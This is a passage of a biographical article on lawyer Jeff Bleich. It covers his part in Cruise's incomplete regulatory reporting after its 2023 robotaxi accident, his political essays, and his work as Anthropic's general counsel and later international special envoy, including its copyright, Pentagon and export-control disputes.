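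Bleich remembered learning of the dragging around noon, at a crisis meeting or just before it. If so, he found out within minutes of the DMV briefing, when Cruise could still have corrected the omission the same day. Quinn Emanuel blamed government affairs staff for not contacting the agencies again. It did not name Bleich in this criticism, but by his own account he knew enough to have contacted them himself. The DMV didn't receive the full video until 13 October.

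Other evidence about him is mixed:

- On the morning of the DMV briefing, Estrada proposed showing a four-second clip of the Nissan hitting the woman, followed by the full video. Bleich agreed. Staff apparently never used the clip, and the plan did include the dragging.
- Employees suggested to Bleich and others that a smaller crisis team should keep meeting. He supported the idea, but nobody carried it out.
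- He knew that NHTSA intended to open an investigation, but neither he nor Estrada joined the call on 13 October at which the agency explained it.

Quinn Emanuel named Bleich in two of its criticisms. It concluded from messages sent after the suspension that he, chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West "were not actively engaged in the regulatory response". It also listed the three among leaders who were disengaged, failed to understand that the government and public needed complete information, or both.

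The messages are the closest thing to a reply from Bleich. He told Vogt that he shared his concern about the omission, and that the staff at the briefings were probably still trying to prove that Cruise hadn't caused the accident. He had been asking them for basic information and was frustrated to find details missing. He wrote that he didn't know if this was "deliberate" or if people simply couldn't remember. He told West that the DMV officials hadn't focused on the end of the video, and "because they did not raise it", his colleagues hadn't addressed it. The investigators reached a similar conclusion about what happened three months later.

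#### The reports to NHTSA

The legal department did worse with its written reports, which internet problems couldn't have affected. NHTSA required Cruise to describe what happened before, during and after a crash, in a report due within a day and in updates after 10 and 30 days. Cruise gave the job largely to a paralegal, who said he hadn't known about the dragging when he drafted the first report. That report, which Bleich's deputy and others had to approve, left out the dragging. So did the second, which no lawyer appears to have reviewed. Quinn Emanuel criticised the department's lack of oversight.

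Bleich had reviewed neither report. At GM's urging, he asked to see the first, then told staff to send the third report early and include the dragging. He wrote on 1 November that the most important thing was "to be complete and accurate". One of his lawyers thought this was unnecessary because a forthcoming recall notice would cover the dragging, but Bleich insisted. Cruise filed the corrected report on 3 November, a month after the accident.

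### Dismissal and the regulators' cases

Cruise dismissed nine executives, including Bleich, in December 2023. Vogt had already resigned. In its statement on the inquiry, Cruise attributed the nine departures to its "deficient response" to the accident and said they included leaders from the legal department, but it did not name anyone or say what each person had done wrong. The published report is dated 24 January 2024, about six weeks after the dismissals, but Quinn Emanuel had briefed the boards of Cruise and GM throughout the inquiry and had advised them to assess the senior leaders.

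The regulators' cases against Cruise ended the following year, after Bleich had left. Cruise had offered the utilities commission $75,000 to settle claims that it had withheld information, and eventually paid $112,500. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports.

The criminal case was the most serious. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors deferred the charge on condition that Cruise kept to the agreement. The admission went further than Quinn Emanuel's findings about the company's intent. But Bleich had not reviewed the false report, which Cruise filed the day after the accident, and the charge was against the company rather than him. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

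## General counsel and then special envoy at Anthropic

### Stanford and the *Persuasion* essays

After Cruise dismissed him, Bleich became a visiting scholar at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. According to *Article Links and Summaries*, part of an online dossier on his career, he was there in the 2024–25 academic year and was writing a book updating Machiavelli's *The Prince*, the sixteenth-century manual on gaining and keeping power.

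Machiavelli also recurs in the essays Bleich wrote that year for *Persuasion*, an online magazine, about President Trump's second term. *Source Bibliography*, from the same dossier, lists three. In "The Five Steps Towards Autocracy" (13 February 2025), Bleich argued that Trump's first weeks back in office looked chaotic but followed a deliberate plan. The steps were to form a militia, consolidate power, intimidate adversaries, declare an emergency and control the message. He cited the pardons for the rioters of 6 January 2021 as evidence of the militia.

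Bleich's *Bluff Justice*, published in Persuasion on 18 March, discusses hints from Trump and his allies that he might ignore court orders. Bleich thought Trump probably wouldn't, since open defiance could bring riots, falling markets and defections in Congress, and might end his presidency. But he thought the threat was still useful because it made legislation against the courts look like a compromise. The Constitution creates only the Supreme Court. Congress controls the lower federal courts, and can narrow what they decide, cut their budgets, close them or impeach their judges. Bleich's main example was a bill from Representative Darrell Issa that would stop lower courts from blocking a president's action for anyone except the plaintiff in the case. He feared that judges would end up as loyal to the president as those in Hungary and Russia were to their leaders.

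Bleich saw a "real likelihood" that Congress would pass such laws. Yet he wrote that even members who supported Trump admitted privately that they didn't want to gut the courts, which they might need against a future liberal president. If so, the laws were perhaps less likely than he feared. His remedies went much further than one might expect from a former State Bar president: huge protests, the threat of general strikes, and a promise from Democratic governors to put their state militias on the protesters' side. He meant these as deterrents, but the militia promise would have had governors preparing for the kind of military standoff he listed among the dangers of open defiance.

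The last of the three essays, "An Open Letter to America's Law Firms" (28 April), addressed his own profession. Trump had issued executive orders against large firms that had represented clients he disliked. By Bleich's count, 21 firms were resisting, nine had given in and promised nearly $1 billion in free legal work, and 170 had taken no position. He called on the profession to organise. Five days earlier, Lawyers Defending American Democracy's *Elite Lawyers Must End Their Silence* (2025) had called on elite firms to join forces against the orders.

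### The "trust race"

Bleich published his main article on AI, "Tool or Trouble: Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Rights", in the same week as that letter. He wrote it with Bradley Strawser for a Harvard journal, the *Social Impact Review* (25 April 2025). It appeared four months before Anthropic's hiring of him became public, so its remark about a "trust race" should not be read as a statement by Anthropic's general counsel.

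Bleich and Strawser argued that AI's effect on human rights depends on how people use it rather than on its technical features, just as a hammer can build a house or break a skull. Their case study was autonomous vehicles, which might save many of the roughly 40,000 people who die on American roads each year but could also bring surveillance, bias and job losses. They concluded that AI companies are competing for trust as well as for better technology, and should work together to set ethical standards early.

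Cruise's case supports the point about trust, since the company lost its permits partly because of its silence towards regulators. But the hammer comparison doesn't fit its accident well. Nobody misused the car, and its own software caused the dragging, so the car's technical features mattered a great deal.

### General counsel

Anthropic confirmed on 22 August 2025 that it had hired Bleich as general counsel. Brian Israel, the previous general counsel, became chief legal officer with what he called a "broader range of responsibilities", and Bleich reported to him. Israel said that he and Bleich would expand the legal team, according to Bloomberg Law. At the time, Anthropic was in talks to raise $10 billion and was recruiting lawyers from OpenAI, Meta, BlackRock and Apple.

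A Stanford Law School speaker biography says that Bleich "leads Anthropic's legal team". News reports often called him the company's top lawyer, but Israel held that role, at least when Bleich started.

Two of Bleich's colleagues, head of product legal Ethan Forrest and deputy general counsel Aparna Sridhar, described the department's work in more detail to Stanford law students in January 2026. The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic lawyers predict AI automation for junior attorney work* (2026) reports that they dealt with copyright disputes, mental health concerns and AI safety rules in many jurisdictions. They said that Anthropic's lawyers spent as much time on foreign regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, as on American law. About half of their own work was management. The article's opening sentence calls Forrest "Anthropic's general counsel", which was Bleich's title, so readers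 could easily attribute some of Forrest's blunter remarks to Bleich, such as his comment that law schools were "doing a terrible job".

### Three disputes

Anthropic had three large legal problems while Bleich was general counsel. He presumably worked on all of them, but news reports don't credit him with any particular decision.

The largest case by dollar amount was *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued over the company's use of their books to train Claude. Anthropic agreed to settle within about a week of the news that it had hired Bleich, Reisinger (2025) reported in *GC Cheat Sheet* on 29 August. He is therefore unlikely to have done much to shape the deal. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over pirated copies of books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (The Rio Times, November 2026).

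Forrest explained to the Stanford students why Anthropic settled. The company thought it had a strong argument that training on books was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission. But a court could award up to $150,000 for each work, and the datasets held millions of books, so "the math quickly gets uncomfortable". At the maximum, damages for 10,000 books would have equaled the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid. The settlement isn't surprising, even if the company's lawyers thought they would probably win on fair use.

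The dispute with the Pentagon began when Anthropic tried to limit how the military could use its AI on battlefields and for surveillance. Contract negotiations collapsed, and the Defense Department effectively blacklisted the company. Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026, calling the courts a "last resort" against unlawful retaliation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Taps Trump-Targeted Law Firm to Fight Blacklisting* (2026). ABA Journal's *AI company Anthropic hires BigLaw firm to fight blacklisting* reports that the company also challenged the department's finding that it was a threat to the American supply chain, and asked the judge to stop the Pentagon from moving AI work to OpenAI and other rivals.

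For this case Anthropic hired WilmerHale, one of the law firms Trump had targeted with orders in 2025. A federal judge had quickly blocked the order against WilmerHale. Three days after Anthropic sued, Bleich said "I like firms that show some spine" when asked about using firms that had fought Trump's orders, according to a Business Insider report that Ubirata Online reposted. He declined to comment on the lawsuit. His answer is consistent with his open letter of the previous April, but it doesn't show that he chose WilmerHale.

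In the third dispute, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order that same month had called for a "voluntary framework" for government access to new models and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the government had nevertheless created a licensing system in practice.

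### Speaking about law and AI

The comparison with self-driving cars came up again on 18 November 2025, when Bleich appeared on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Bleich, 2025). He and the host, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, discussed how lawyers work at a leading AI company and how Bleich's time in the autonomous vehicle business had prepared him for the legal uncertainties of governing AI.

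Cruise had depended on state permits, but Anthropic did not need a comparable permit to release a model in 2025. By June 2026, however, the federal government had shown that it could cut off customers' access to Anthropic's best models at short notice, much as California had taken Cruise's cars off the road.

Bleich's remarks on how lawyers charge attracted more attention. On 12 March 2026 he sat on a panel at the American Bar Association's White Collar Crime Institute in San Diego with senior lawyers from Google, IBM and the insurer Liberty Mutual. He told the audience that the billable hour wasn't the answer and that "we've known it for a long time". Almost two decades earlier, he had called hourly billing "corrupting" in his column as State Bar president.

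His main complaint, that hourly billing sets firms' interests against their clients', hadn't changed much. Legal Cheek's *AI will destroy the billable hour, says Anthropic's top lawyer* reports that he now also expected AI to remove the work "that allow[s] people to become wealthy off of tedious work", though the headline is stronger than anything the article quotes from him. Bleich assured the firms that Anthropic still valued them and wouldn't "cheap out and starve you". He predicted that firms that found a better way of charging would overtake the others.

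The other panellists largely agreed. Damon Hart of Liberty Mutual said that clients now pay for strategy and results, and Anne Robinson, IBM's general counsel, invited firms to propose fees that reflected the outcomes both sides wanted. Everyone on the panel worked for a company that buys legal services, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that firms will change. Anthropic also sells AI that can do some of the tedious work.

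Critics of the billable hour already thought in the mid-2010s that "Big Data" and early AI might end it, according to TaxProf Blog (2025), which published its account three months before Bleich spoke. The blog's explanation is that hourly billing survived because it divides risk in a way that lawyers and clients can generally accept. If a firm charges a fixed fee and the other side drags the case out, the firm loses money. Under hourly billing, the client pays for the extra work but pays less if the case ends early. AI may make research and drafting much cheaper without making it easier to predict how long an opponent will fight.

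Firms also have a strong financial reason to keep hourly billing. Most corporate firms depend on maximising billable hours, and Best Law Firms' *AI Is Killing the Billable Hour* notes that higher hourly rates have helped many of them reach record revenues and profits. A firm whose lawyers need fewer hours can try to raise its rates again. Bleich describes the bad incentives of hourly billing convincingly, but the same incentives existed in 2008, and firms have profited from them since.

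How much work AI will remove is also uncertain. Forrest told the Stanford students that the structured tasks firms give to first- and second-year lawyers are "a machine's job now". Yet he and Sridhar put the saving in Anthropic's own department, as of January 2026, at one hour per lawyer per day, which is useful but much less than it would take to replace a junior lawyer. An in-house department may be a poor guide to large firms, though, because large firms do more of the routine work Forrest described.

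### International special envoy

In August 2026, about a year after hiring Bleich as general counsel, Anthropic made him international special envoy and appointed Elena Leichty to replace him. Leichty had joined the company in 2023 as associate general counsel, according to Legal Business. Bleich's new job is a policy role in which he represents the company and has no diplomatic status.

The change came after Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer on 4 August. Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, which had granted Bleich's petition for Hong Yen Chang. He had led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace until July and had sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust since January. He left the trust, an independent body of four people meant to hold the company to its public mission, to take the job.

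It isn't clear how Bleich and Cuéllar divide their work. According to Horvitz & Levy's *Former Justice Cuéllar takes new corporate AI position* (2026), Anthropic said Cuéllar would lead its "policy, strategic international engagement, and government relationships worldwide". That covers almost anything an international envoy might do, so Bleich probably works within Cuéllar's area, though Bleich may not report to him.

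The most obvious difference between Cuéllar and Bleich is their relationship with the Trump administration. Cuéllar's tasks include finding common ground with it, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (2026), although he, like Bleich, once worked in Obama's White House. Bleich would have been an awkward choice for that task because he had accused Trump in print of following a plan for autocracy. His years in Canberra and continuing ties to Australia better qualify him to deal with other governments. It would be a guess to say that Anthropic considered any of this when it moved him.

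The Stanford speaker biography and *Jeff Bleich*, a March 2026 copy of his Wikipedia article, both predate the change and list him as general counsel, his title until August.
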